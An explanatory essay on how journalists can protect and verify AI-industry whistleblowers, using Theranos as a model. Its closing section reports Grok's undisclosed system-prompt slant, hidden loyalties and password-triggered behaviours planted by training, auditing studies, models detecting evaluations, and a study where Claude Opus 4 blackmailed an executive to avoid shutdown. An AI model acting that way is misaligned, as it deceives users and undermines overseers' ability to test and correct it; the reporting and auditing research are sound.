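A lawyer is the next safest person to tell, and a source would do well to see one before calling a reporter, as Rosendorff did. The trade secrets immunity covers a confidential disclosure to a lawyer made in order to report a violation, and the lawyer can then work out what the contract says and which agency to approach. Semafor's *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* describes Psst, an organisation that offers free advice and connects tech employees who have similar concerns. Those connections could help an engineer who has seen one odd usage log find out whether a colleague has seen another.

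California law protects employees who complain to their employer, but doing so is a poor choice if the chief executive is the culprit. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to offer staff an anonymous channel and to brief their officers and directors on the complaints, leaving out any officer or director whom a complaint accuses. Retaliation is still hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues write that in January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had objected to a product launch. The company said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Neither outsiders nor employees deciding whether to complain can tell who is right.

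No American law in the table protects a person who takes the same facts to a journalist. Bullock and Arnold (2025) point out in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* that Grassley's bill wouldn't change this, because it leaves out disclosures to the media and to watchdog groups. Federal labour law lets ordinary employees talk to the press together about their pay and working conditions, but a chief executive's private use of a model would rarely count as either. An employee who talked to a reporter today would break their contract, as Tyler Shultz did in 2015, and would have to hope that a judge took their side.

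Reporting to an agency first would help such a source somewhat, because it protects the source for the report itself and creates a dated record that a reporter can later ask about. The agency may or may not have the power to act on the report.

European law is more favourable to the press. The Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects a person who goes public after reporting to an authority that takes no appropriate action within three months, or six in some cases. It also protects someone who goes public straight away with reasonable grounds to believe that the breach is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. The same protection applies if the person reasonably expects that a report to the authorities would bring retaliation, or would fail because, for example, somebody may destroy the evidence. That could easily be the case when a chief executive controls the usage logs.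 A source who meets any of these conditions, and reasonably believes the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach, is not liable for breaking an NDA.

The EU's AI Act extends the directive to breaches of the act, and under its timetable this took effect on August 2, 2026. The European Commission's AI Office had opened a secure reporting tool in November 2025. But the act mostly regulates products, and it leaves out research and testing before a model goes on the market. Its preamble also exempts some purely internal uses that affect nobody's rights. Reading a regulator's email does affect somebody's rights, and it would break other EU rules on privacy and network security that the directive covers. The unlocked model might fall outside these rules. The protections would also help an engineer in Paris or Dublin much more than one in San Francisco, where most frontier companies employ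 their staff.

Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so British law also matters. The Employment Rights Act voids any agreement that would stop a worker from making a protected disclosure. A disclosure to the press can qualify if the worker reasonably believes it to be substantially true, isn't making it for money, and has already told the employer or a regulator or has good reason to fear doing so. The disclosure must also be reasonable in all the circumstances, so the worker still has to guess to some extent whether it will qualify.

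### OpenAI's exit agreements

The best-known secrecy contracts in the AI industry covered more than confidential information. OpenAI had been getting departing employees to accept a lifelong non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticism of the company, even criticism based on public facts.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting in OpenAI's governance and safety teams, resigned in April 2024 because he had lost confidence in the company. On May 11 he wrote on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, that he had refused to sign the exit agreement. He said this had cost him equity worth about 85 percent of his family's net worth. The equity was vested, meaning he had already earned it, and AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* reports press estimates that put its value between $1.7 million and $2 million.

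On May 17 Vox reporter Kelsey Piper published the terms. In a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog, she wrote that the agreement forbade former employees to criticise OpenAI for the rest of their lives, and that even admitting it existed was a violation. Anyone who refused to sign or broke the agreement could lose all their vested equity.

AIWI says that OpenAI's exit agreements appear to have carried the threat since 2017. The practice could stay hidden for so long because the people who knew the terms best had promised not to mention them. Kokotajlo was free to talk about the agreement because he had refused to sign it. The arrangement worked only while everyone signed, and his refusal and one reporter's work were enough to end it.

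OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of Piper's article, and the next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would not cancel anyone's vested equity. He apologised and said he hadn't known that the paperwork allowed it. Vox then reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on the provisions. The company dropped non-disparagement from its standard exit agreement and promised to release former employees from it, except where the obligation was mutual. Of the perhaps more than 500 people who signed, five have said publicly that OpenAI released them, though most people have no particular reason to announce it.

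On June 4, 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, six of them anonymous, published an open letter titled *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements against criticism about risk, set up anonymous channels for concerns, support open criticism, and refrain from punishing employees who share confidential information about risks. They argued that ordinary whistleblower law was not enough because it mostly covers illegal acts, and many of the dangers they feared were not yet regulated.

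The letter contained few specifics. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* suggested this was because the signatories were still bound by agreements they had accepted as a condition of working at the company. Kokotajlo had said in May that this was true of him. He had refused the exit agreement, but the confidentiality agreement he signed when he joined was still in force.

OpenAI's reversal therefore let former employees say they distrusted the company's leaders, but not describe what those leaders had done with an unreleased model, which a reporter investigating leadership misuse would need to know. The reversal also didn't change the law, as Bullock and Arnold note, and other AI companies could still offer their staff similar contracts. In July 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the SEC that the company's NDAs broke federal whistleblower rules, but no public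 outcome has followed.

### What the companies promise now

After the scandal, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote in July 2024 that the company was removing non-disparagement terms from its standard severance agreements and wouldn't enforce existing ones. In October 2024, OpenAI published its policy on raising concerns, which it expanded in January 2026. The policy bans retaliation and confirms that employees may report to government agencies. AIWI doubts that the ban is legally binding and finds it unclear whether the people who handle complaints are independent of the legal department and the executives.

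The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index has scored AI companies on whether they say that their agreements cannot block whistleblowing about safety. In results reported by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) in January 2026, Anthropic got 10 out of 10, OpenAI and Google got 7, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies got 0. Such policies can't do much for people who haven't read them, and most of the insiders at frontier companies whom AIWI surveyed didn't know whether their employer had one, according to *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview with AIWI's founder.

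*Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026) reported in October that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at DeepMind, had resigned over its military work. Her contract included a lifelong non-disparagement clause, but she criticised the company anyway. She told Breese (2026), in *‘Nice face of the devil’*, that she had been prepared for Google to fire her, but "being sued by Google is different".

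After she and another researcher left, colleagues in Britain checked their own contracts and found the same clause. Dozens joined an internal discussion about it. One told The Washington Post that even if the clause was unenforceable, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people" (quoted in Wilkins, *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth*, 2026). Google's first concession covered only new hires, according to *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (IBTimes UK, 2026). An executive then told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against former employees who criticised it.

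Both companies retreated within weeks of unfavourable press, before any court had ruled, which is some encouragement for reporters. But a promise not to enforce a clause leaves the clause in the contract, and a later management might decide to enforce it.

When Meta's former policy director Sarah Wynn-Williams published *Careless People*, a memoir of her time there, the company used an arbitration clause in her contract to bar her from promoting it. The book stayed on sale, but she couldn't discuss it. Transformer describes her on a London stage in late 2025, miming sealed lips whenever the conversation turned to Facebook. Arbitration replaces a court with a private decision-maker, usually behind closed doors. Grassley's bill would prevent companies from forcing whistleblowers' retaliation claims into arbitration.

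### Millions in equity, and facts that are dangerous to publish

Shultz has told students that he could take the risk of speaking out partly because he was young. An AI researcher a few years into the job may have far more to lose. Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth just to keep the right to criticise, without revealing anything confidential. According to the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, whom AIWI quotes, everyone before Kokotajlo had signed. If so, the threat worked on nearly everyone for about seven years.

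OpenAI's promise removed the threat to equity that people have already earned. But employees who lose their jobs still lose whatever they would have earned by staying, which at these companies can be a fortune. This high pay can also help reporters, because a researcher who left two years ago and has sold a few million dollars' worth of shares could pay a legal bill like the Shultz family's without selling a house. Wealthy former employees may be the best people to approach about money and contracts, though they are less likely to know what an executive did last month.

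AI insiders may also know things that ought to stay secret. If Carreyrou had printed Theranos's exact recipe for diluting blood, a competitor might have benefited, but probably no patient would have suffered. Some secrets of a frontier model could be more dangerous to reveal. LawAI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about such models could help hostile governments or criminals reproduce dangerous capabilities. It could also let a rival obtain a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained program, by hiring one employee.

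A source can often expose wrongdoing without revealing dangerous technical details. Suppose a company releases a model after its own tests show that users can trick it into helping them make a biological weapon. The public needs to know that managers saw the result and released the model anyway, but not how the trick works. In the covert-use case, a story needs to establish who ran the model, when, and against whom, but it can omit the software flaw that let the model in. A careful reporter would agree on this with the source at the start and decline material that the story doesn't require. However, an outside expert may want to see the omitted details before believing the rest.

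Sources who disclose classified information have much less legal protection. Breaking an NDA usually leads to a lawsuit, but giving national defence secrets to a reporter is a federal crime under the Espionage Act, and American courts have not accepted the defence that the public needed to know. Reality Winner, a contractor for the National Security Agency, gave The Intercept a single classified report on Russian election hacking and was sentenced in 2018 to more than five years in prison. The trade secrets immunity does not protect a source from an Espionage Act charge. The EU directive leaves classified material to national law, and British law does not protect a disclosure that is itself a crime. In the United States, a source can lawfully take classified information to inspectors general and the intelligence committees of Congress, but even the source's own lawyer may need a security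 clearance to hear the details.

Reporters can still learn about disputes over military work. AIWI's list of anonymous disclosures includes one from January 2026 about demands the Pentagon had made of Anthropic. But an executive could hide personal use of a model fairly well by running it alongside a classified project, where colleagues expect to be told nothing. An engineer who noticed something odd there could not safely ask a reporter to help find out what it was. A 2009 executive order forbids officials to classify information to conceal lawbreaking, which is roughly Shultz's principle applied to state secrets, but an engineer who relied on it and turned out to be wrong could go to prison.

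## How the Journal checked claims about blood tests

Rosendorff, Shultz and Cheung risked a lawsuit to tell Carreyrou about machines he could not examine himself. They made two allegations that needed different evidence. One was that Theranos ran most of its tests on other companies' machines, and anyone who had worked in the lab could see whether that was true. The other, that some results were wrong, was harder to establish, because every laboratory gets some results wrong and a worker who has seen a few bad ones may not know how common they are.

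### Which machine ran which test

A former senior employee gave Carreyrou a breakdown of Theranos's tests as they stood at the end of 2014. The SEC (2018) later published its own breakdown in a complaint accusing Balwani of fraud.

| How Theranos ran the test | Former employee's count, late 2014 | SEC count, at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| On the Edison | 15 | 12 |
| On a modified commercial machine, from a small sample | About 60, using dilution | 50 to 60 |
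| By ordinary laboratory methods | About 130, on blood from a vein | More than 100, some of them sent to outside labs |

The former employee counted 15 tests run on the Edison, out of about 205, or 7 percent. Theranos objected that its device could do more than that, but 15 was slightly too high, an error in the company's favor. Rosendorff testified that the Edison never ran more than 12 kinds of test on patients, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Brief for the United States as Appellee* (2023). Holmes admitted the same limit on the witness stand, Good Morning America reported.

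The appeals court also put the number at 12, in an opinion reprinted in the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Appendix* (2026). The judges added that Theranos had developed 300 tests for small samples. That may partly explain the company's objection, since it is easy to say a company "can" do a test its scientists have developed, even if no patient has ever had it.

The Edison ran so few tests because it could do only one kind, the immunoassay, which uses antibodies that stick to the substance the lab is looking for. The Edison measured the light this produced. Carreyrou told Ritholtz that there are about half a dozen big classes of blood test, each with its own techniques and instruments. Once a lab has used up a drop of blood on a couple of immunoassays, it has none left for the other classes. Holmes wanted a later device, the miniLab, to do them all, but it was not ready in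 time for the Walgreens launch. In July 2013, two months before the launch, she and Balwani asked their engineers to adapt commercial machines to finger-prick samples, according to the SEC.

Not everyone at Theranos could have confirmed this. The SEC alleges that Balwani told lab staff to use code names for the commercial machines in the company's computer system so that colleagues elsewhere wouldn't find out. An employee from another department could therefore have honestly contradicted Rosendorff, so Carreyrou needed sources who had been in the lab.

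Some evidence also came from Theranos itself. While he was reporting, the company deleted the sentence "Many of our tests require only a few drops of blood" from its website. Its general counsel, Heather King, said the change was for "marketing accuracy". After Boies's concession about the device, Theranos no longer really disputed that it used other companies' machines, only how much it used them, and it wouldn't give a number.

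### Diluted blood and burst cells

Siemens machines work well, so Theranos's use of them was embarrassing but didn't by itself put any patient at risk. The problem was that the machines need a normal-sized sample and a finger prick yields much less, so Theranos staff diluted the blood to make up the volume.

An example with invented numbers shows why that matters. Suppose a machine is approved to measure a substance between 20 and 200 units, and its readings can be off by up to 2 units in either direction. If a patient's true level is 50, testing the blood in the normal way gives a reading between 48 and 52, an error of at most 4 percent.

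Now a technician dilutes the sample fivefold. The level falls to 10, which is below the machine's approved range, so nobody has verified that the machine is accurate there. Even if it is still off by no more than 2 units, it may read anywhere from 8 to 12. The lab then multiplies the reading by five to estimate the patient's level, and reports a figure between 40 and 60. The possible error is five times as large as before, at 20 percent. If healthy people have levels between 45 and 55, the lab may tell a healthy patient that something is wrong.

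The dilution also has to be exact. If the technician dilutes the sample 5.5-fold and the lab multiplies the reading by five, the result is 9 percent too low even if the machine makes no error.

In a real machine, part of the error usually shrinks along with the reading, and scaling the result back up makes that part no larger than it would have been without dilution. So dilution raises the risk of a wrong answer without guaranteeing one, which is roughly what the experts told Carreyrou. Timothy Hamill, vice chairman of laboratory medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, said that diluting a sample "introduces more potential for error" and that doing it often was poor practice. Labs do sometimes dilute blood when a level is too high for the machine, for instance to measure the size of a drug overdose, because dilution brings the level down into the approved range. According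 to the former employees, dilution at Theranos pushed levels below that range.

King, who had called the company's methods trade secrets, also said that dilution was common in laboratories, that regulators knew what Theranos did, and that its methods did not make its results less accurate.

Potassium tests had a separate problem, which began before the blood reached any machine. Getting enough blood from a fingertip requires squeezing it, which bursts some of the red blood cells. The lab measures potassium in the fluid around the cells, but the cells themselves hold it at about 25 times that concentration. By a rough calculation, bursting two or three cells in every hundred is enough to push a healthy person's reading above the normal range. Doctors take a high reading seriously because too much potassium can stop the heart.

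An error of this kind always goes in the same direction, so repeating the test and averaging the results doesn't remove it. Laboratory scientists had known about the problem for decades. One former employee told Carreyrou that some of Theranos's potassium results were so high that the patients would have had to be dead for the results to be right. These results were unusually good evidence of error because nobody needed a second laboratory to confirm that they were wrong. King denied any problem with the potassium test.

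### The split samples

The best evidence about the Edison itself came from proficiency testing, which a lab passes if its results are close to the average of a group of similar labs. In early 2014, Theranos divided some of its proficiency-testing samples in two, and staff ran one half on the Edison and the other on commercial machines.

The two halves gave different results for vitamin D, two thyroid hormones and prostate cancer. Senior lab employees took both sets of results to Balwani. One of them wrote that he had read "through the regulations more finely" and asked which set Theranos should report. Balwani replied the next day, copying Holmes, that he was "extremely irritated and frustrated by folks with no legal background" taking legal positions. He said the samples "should have never run on Edisons." Former employees said he then ordered the lab to keep proficiency samples off the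 Edison and report only the results from the commercial machines.

Under the federal rule, a lab must handle these samples "in the same manner as it tests patient specimens" and use its routine methods. Former employees said Theranos was routinely using the Edison for patients' vitamin D, thyroid and prostate tests at the time. If they were right, the regulator was evaluating different machines from the ones that produced those patients' results.

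Carreyrou had a state official's reading of the rule to rely on. Shultz, writing under his alias, had described the practice to New York's public-health laboratory in March 2014. Stephanie Shulman, who ran its programme for evaluating labs, replied that it would violate state and federal requirements and sounded like "a form of PT [proficiency testing] cheating". She was judging an anonymous description, so her email couldn't show that Theranos had done it. But she had no stake in the matter, and she gave her opinion nearly a year before Carreyrou began his reporting.

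Parts of Theranos's defence were reasonable. King said that staff had used leftover samples for extra experiments and that the company had never failed a proficiency test. She said Balwani's instructions followed "alternative assessment procedures", which Theranos had adopted because its technology was unique. There was no group of similar labs to compare its results with, and the preservatives in the samples could interfere with the device.

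A comparison with similar machines assumes that similar machines exist. If preservatives interfered with the Edison, its odd results on preserved samples would not prove that it gave wrong results on fresh blood from patients. But reporting the results of a Siemens machine doesn't solve that problem, because it gives the regulator no information about the Edison.

Theranos could have settled the question by taking blood from the same people by finger and by vein, testing both samples, and showing doctors the results. Carmen Washington, a nurse at a Walgreens clinic in Phoenix, asked for this comparison after seeing strange potassium and thyroid results. She told Carreyrou that the company was "never able to produce" it. King said that Theranos had shown Washington detailed accuracy data. The Journal printed both statements, and readers could not tell which was right, though a company with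 good data had good reason to publish it.

King also confirmed that the Edison's results had differed from those of conventional equipment on several tests. This put Carreyrou in a much stronger position than if Theranos had been able to deny everything, because both sides accepted the main fact in the emails and disagreed about what it meant.

The emails had other advantages over interviews. A company can call former employees bitter or confused, but Balwani had written his reply more than a year before the story, with no newspaper in mind. By copying Holmes, he also created a record that she had received it. But the emails couldn't prove which of the two disagreeing machines, if either, was right. The employees concluded that the Edison was probably wrong.

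Outside experts such as Hamill could judge whether frequent dilution was sound practice, but only insiders could tell them that Theranos was doing it.

Carreyrou also printed some weaker evidence. Rochelle Gibbons, whose late husband Ian had been one of Theranos's leading scientists, said he "told me nothing was working". Her account is second-hand, and Ian Gibbons died in May 2013, before the company sold any tests to the public. It supports the claim that the technology had a troubled history, but it can't show what the lab was doing in 2014.

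### "A handful of patient anecdotes"

Maureen Glunz, an estate agent in Arizona, went to Theranos a few days before Thanksgiving in 2014 because of a ringing in her ear. Her results showed abnormally high glucose, calcium, total protein and three liver enzymes. Her doctor feared a stroke and sent her to an emergency room. Two days after the Theranos test, the hospital's tests found nothing abnormal.

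She is probably also the unnamed estate agent in Vesely's record of Carreyrou's talk. That patient spent four hours in the emergency department, had two MRI scans and paid $3,000 out of pocket. Carreyrou called her "Exhibit A of an inaccurate lab report".

Gary Betz, an internist in Phoenix, had a patient who took blood-pressure medicine and needed a routine potassium check. In August 2014 Theranos reported a level close to what doctors consider critical. Three days later another laboratory repeated the test and got a normal result.

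King replied that results commonly vary between laboratories and that Glunz's diet and medication could have affected her results. She pointed out that Betz's nurses had kept sending patients to Theranos until early 2015. She also said it was misleading to draw conclusions from "a handful of patient anecdotes".

Her statistical objection was correct. Laboratories usually set the normal range for a test so that about 95 percent of healthy people fall inside it. If a healthy person takes 20 tests and the results are independent, the chance that at least one falls outside is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Many of those results will look normal when the test is repeated, at any laboratory. Carreyrou had also gone to Phoenix to look for people with suspicious results, so the number he found can't be used to estimate how many others there were.

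But chance doesn't explain Glunz's results well. She had six abnormal results from one visit, and within two days all six measurements were normal. Hamill said some of the things Theranos measured should stay fairly steady over long periods.

But King didn't mention a weakness in Glunz's case. Theranos had drawn her blood from a vein in her arm, so her results can't show whether finger-prick tests were unreliable, and they almost certainly didn't come from the Edison. They suggest that the lab also made mistakes with ordinary blood draws, which was bad for patients but wasn't the main allegation.

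Betz's patient fits the allegation better. Falsely high potassium is the error that squeezing a finger would produce, and former employees said that Theranos had trouble with its potassium test earlier the same year. Carreyrou doesn't say how the company took her blood, so the fit is not perfect. Nurse Washington's doubts about thyroid results match the emails, in which the Edison and the commercial machines gave different results for two thyroid hormones. In these cases, patients' carers and laboratory staff described the same faults without having met.

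The documents answered part of King's objection. Theranos's own staff had seen unexplained discrepancies in the results of certain tests, so the complaints about those tests were much less likely to be due to chance, but the documents did not show how often patients got wrong results. About a dozen doctors and nurses had complained to the company in its first year of public testing, according to a person familiar with the matter, while Theranos said it had tested millions of patients. Arizona's attorney general and health department had received no complaints.

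Carreyrou printed those figures, along with other points in the company's favour. A doctor in Menlo Park was excited that results sometimes arrived within 15 minutes. The Food and Drug Administration had cleared Theranos's herpes test in July 2015. That was stronger evidence than one doctor's opinion, but it covered only one of the more than 120 tests the company had submitted. Theranos later pressed several of the doctors and patients to disown what they had told the Journal.

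Nobody is now likely to find out the true error rate. Holmes said the lab's database held every patient result and the data from its quality checks. A grand jury demanded a working copy. According to the U.S. Attorney's Office, the government received one it couldn't open, and four days later Theranos took the original out of service, which made the data impossible to recover.

### The reporter's own blood

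Carreyrou also had his own blood tested at a Theranos centre, though this would have produced only one more anecdote. Holmes and Balwani worried about the test and discussed intervening in it, in messages that prosecutors showed at her trial, according to the Journal report quoted by Roush (2021), in *Holmes*. Prosecutors say the plan was for him to get a finger prick instead of a needle in the arm. When a prosecutor asked Holmes about efforts to control his visit to the Arizona centre, she answered "I don't remember that", Bloomberg reported.

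A finger prick would have given the Journal's reporter a false picture of the service. Throughout 2014 Theranos kept promising Walgreens that fewer than 10 percent of patients would need a needle, but the share never fell below 40 percent. Jenny Gold, a radio reporter, got a more accurate view in Palo Alto, where she watched one patient after another get a needle. This may have been because the company had less warning of which patients she would meet.

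Theranos invited important guests to watch its device at work, as the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit described. The guests believed the device was testing their blood, but it was running a "null protocol", a program that tested nothing, while staff ran some of the samples on commercial machines out of sight. Walgreens executives saw such a demonstration in August 2013. The head of an investment fund went to a Walgreens as a customer and had blood drawn from his arm with a needle. This should have made him suspicious, but Holmes and Balwani assured him that their device had still done the test.

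Carreyrou would have faced the same difficulty. A customer can compare a result with another laboratory's but can't tell which machine produced it. If the company knows who the customer is, the result itself may not be typical. The Phoenix patients' results were better evidence than a reporter's would have been, because Theranos had no reason to treat the patients' blood with special care.

### The Mount Sinai study

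While Carreyrou was still reporting, researchers at the Icahn School of Medicine at Mount Sinai, in New York, were running a systematic comparison that a newspaper couldn't. They recruited 60 healthy adults in Phoenix and compared 22 common tests at Theranos, which took blood from the finger, and at its big competitors Quest and LabCorp, which took it from a vein. Their paper, *Evaluation of direct-to-consumer low-volume lab tests in healthy adults* (Kidd, Schadt and Dudley, 2016), appeared in March 2016, five months after Carreyrou's first article.

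The volunteers gave their blood between July 27 and July 31, 2015, according to FDAnews' *Theranos Questions Findings That Cast a Shadow on its Tests*. Parloff (2016) reports in *Theranos Is Dealt Another Blow, With ‘Abnormal’ Results In New Lab Study* that the researchers took 14 samples from each person and obtained more than 18,000 measurements.

BioPharma Dive reported that 12.2 percent of Theranos's results fell outside the normal range, compared with 8.3 percent at LabCorp and 7.5 percent at Quest. At those rates, a healthy person taking all 22 tests would average between two and three abnormal results from Theranos and fewer than two from either competitor. Theranos's total cholesterol readings also averaged about 9 percent lower, which could lead a doctor to withhold a drug that a patient needed. About 2 percent of its samples produced no result, according to The Next Web (2016),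 which almost never happened at the other two companies.

These differences are real but not enormous. Joel Dudley, one of the senior researchers, said in a statement quoted in The Scientist's *Inaccurate Cholesterol Tests from Theranos* that most of the variation was "within clinically accepted ranges", though several inaccurate results would have led to wrong medical decisions. Kidd and colleagues found significant differences between the services on 15 of the 22 measurements. Some of the variation was between LabCorp and Quest, and results also changed with the time of day. King had similarly told the Journal that laboratories often disagree.

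Theranos argued that taking a large sample from a volunteer's arm before pricking the finger could have spoiled the study's finger-prick results. The researchers replied that they had pricked the finger first in half of the cases. The company also accused two of them of a conflict of interest over their links to NuMedii, a firm it described as a potential competitor. They answered that NuMedii worked on drug discovery and had no plans to test blood.

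Theranos also fairly criticised the researchers for not sending samples to a reference laboratory of the highest standard, such as those at the Centers for Disease Control, and an independent pathologist, Frederick Kiechle, agreed. Without that comparison, the researchers could show that Theranos's results differed from those of two established companies, but not exactly how accurate each of the three was. Kiechle still thought Parloff's readers should know that the study was about as well organised as anyone could wish, given how little Theranos disclosed. Because all the volunteers were healthy, the researchers also couldn't measure how often Theranos missed a disease, which may be the more dangerous mistake for a patient.

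The study probably didn't test the Edison, though it is often taken as proof that the device didn't work. Prosecutors say that Theranos had stopped using the Edison by July 2015. The device could also do only immunoassays, and cholesterol tests and blood-cell counts need other methods. The researchers were most likely measuring finger-prick blood run on adapted commercial machines. Their results therefore help support what former employees had said about small samples. The split proficiency samples and the accounts of staff who ran the Edison are better evidence about the device itself.

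### Why outsiders could check at all

Carreyrou and the Mount Sinai researchers could do this work because Theranos sold its tests to anyone who walked into a store. Holmes had made it easier by successfully lobbying for an Arizona law that let people order blood tests without a doctor. If Theranos had served only the army or a few drug companies, no family doctor would have seen the results and posted a review on Yelp for a reporter to find.

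Other labs' results could also be compared with the company's. LabCorp, Quest and any hospital could test for the same substances, usually within a day or two, without knowing how the Edison worked. Carreyrou didn't have to understand a trade secret to see that one test showed a patient with a dangerous potassium level and another showed a normal level three days later.

The comparison was meaningful because medicine already had a standard of accuracy. A blood sample has a true potassium level, laboratories report it in the same units, and doctors broadly agree on which levels are dangerous. Federal rules set out how a lab must prove that it can measure such things. Theranos could argue that its methods were unique, but its results could still be judged by that standard.

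None of these checks could reveal what went on inside the lab. A patient with a second test could show that a Theranos result was wrong, but only someone who had worked in the lab could explain that the blood had come from a squeezed finger, that a technician had diluted it, and that a Siemens machine had tested it.

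## How a reporter could check claims about a frontier model

A chatbot's answer, unlike a blood test result, often has no true value to check it against. Two honest chatbots will summarise the objections to a bill differently, and nobody can look up the correct summary. A reporter can still check a good deal about a frontier model, but how much depends on where the evidence is, which differs greatly across the three hypothetical cases.

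| Case | Evidence that would exist | Who holds it | What an outsider could test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret loyalty | Slanted answers; records of the altered training | Customers have the answers, the company has the records | The released model's answers |
| Covert use | Usage and network logs; traces of the break-in; campaign messages | The company, the regulator's technical staff, and the voters who got the messages | Whether somebody broke in, but not which model did it |
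| Unlocked model | The order to create it; account settings; computing records | The company | Nothing |

Any allegation that a lab's leaders misused a model contains two claims that need different proof. The first is that the model did something, such as slanting an answer or entering a mail server, which an expert with enough access can test. The second is that a leader intended it. Testing a model can't show intent, so a reporter has to rely on documents and witnesses, as Carreyrou did when he printed Balwani's email about the proficiency samples.

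### What Grok's users could show

Several times in 2025, members of the public caught Grok, the model released by Elon Musk's company xAI, favouring Musk or following instructions that xAI had not announced. These episodes are the closest parallel in AI to Phoenix doctors sending Theranos patients to a second laboratory.

In February, users turned on a setting that displays Grok 3's reasoning and asked who spread the most misinformation on X, Musk's social network. The reasoning mentioned an instruction to ignore sources saying that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. The instruction was in the system prompt, text that a company puts before every conversation and users don't normally see. People posted screenshots, and others repeated the question. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the line was real. He said that an employee had added it without asking anyone, that Musk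 had no part in it, and that the company had removed it.

On May 14, Grok began answering unrelated questions on X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, a subject Musk had often posted about. Jen Golbeck, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland, posted a photograph from a dog show, asked Grok whether it was true, and got an answer about white genocide. xAI then said somebody had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company didn't name the person but promised to publish Grok's system prompts from then on.

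When Grok started praising Hitler in July, outsiders could look up its published prompt and see that xAI had recently added a line telling Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. xAI deleted the line, apologised, and blamed an update that had been live for 16 hours.

xAI released Grok 4 the same week. The programmer Simon Willison asked it for a one-word answer on whom it supported, Israel or Palestine. The screen showed Grok searching X for Musk's posts on the subject before it answered "Israel". Other users saw similar searches, though one reported that Grok had looked up its own earlier statements and chosen "Palestine". Willison found nothing in the system prompt about consulting Musk. He guessed that the model had connected two facts, that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI. The company gave much the same explanation a few days later and changed the prompt.

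The users had good evidence because anyone could repeat the questions, many of the answers were public, and Grok displayed its searches and some of its reasoning. xAI admitted the behaviour each time, but the public had only the company's word for who was responsible. In May, someone had clearly typed an instruction, but users could not see who. In July, a newspaper that accused Musk of ordering Grok to consult him would probably have been wrong.

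A chief executive who wanted a model to have a lasting secret loyalty would also be unwise to write it into the system prompt, because users can often get a model to repeat its prompt. Training would instead put the loyalty in the model's weights, which can't be read as text.

### Looking for a loyalty meant to stay hidden

Suppose a hidden behaviour appears on one prompt in 10,000. A reporter who sends 1,000 random prompts has about a 10 percent chance (1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰) of seeing it at least once. Raising the chance to 95 percent takes about 30,000 prompts, which is practical because a program can send them and another model can sort the answers. Recognising the behaviour is harder, because a summary that leaves out the best argument against a bill looks much like any other summary.

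An executive could also make the behaviour depend on a password. Three words from a vocabulary of 50,000 give 125 trillion possible passwords, and a tester who checked a million every second would need about four years to try them all.

An insider can greatly shorten the search. Suppose a source says that the model favours one supplier, in which the chief executive secretly owns shares. The reporter could write 100 pairs of equally good bids, put the supplier's name on a randomly chosen bid in each pair, and ask the model to choose. A neutral model would pick the supplier about 50 times, and would pick it 70 or more times in only about one in 25,000 such experiments. The reporter should then give the same bids to other companies' models, since online praise for a famous supplier may lead all of them to favour it.

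Researchers have practised this kind of search by planting hidden objectives in models. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein, Bricken and colleagues (2025) trained a model to please the automated graders used in its training, even where the graders were mistaken, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams who didn't know the objective then had three days to investigate the model. The three teams given its weights and training data found the objective. The fourth could only send prompts, as a customer would, and failed. A reporter would have the same limited access as the fourth team, although one team's failure is weak evidence.

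In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang, Bowman and colleagues (2025) later gave the same model to an AI agent. The agent found the objective in 13 percent of its attempts, and the rate rose to 42 percent when the researchers pooled findings from many attempts.

*AuditBench* (2026) is closer to the secret-loyalty case and a little more encouraging for outsiders. Its researchers built 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, including secret loyalties in international politics, and trained them not to confess. An AI auditor did best when it had another model write many varied prompts for the model being tested, a method that needs no access to the tested model's weights. But the auditor's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour, and auditing was harder when they had trained the models more thoroughly not to confess. An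 executive with a frontier company's staff and computers could presumably train a model more thoroughly still. The investigators in all these experiments also knew that there was something to find.

A model may also pass a test because it recognises that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues, 2025) asked models to tell test transcripts from real ones. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright, Larson and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this ability can affect a model's behaviour. The researchers put Claude Opus 4 in a fictional company where it could blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. It did so in 55 percent of the runs in which it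 stated that the situation was real, but in under 7 percent of those in which it stated that it was in a test. Because the runs were grouped by what the model stated, other differences between them may explain part of this very large gap.

An AI company might recognise the test and give a known reporter's account a clean version of its model, much as Theranos ran a program that tested nothing when important guests came to watch. A reporter would do better to use ordinary customers' accounts, save every answer in full with its date and the model's version, and have somebody else repeat the prompts. If the company supplies the suspect version only to government departments, an official has to run the prompts.

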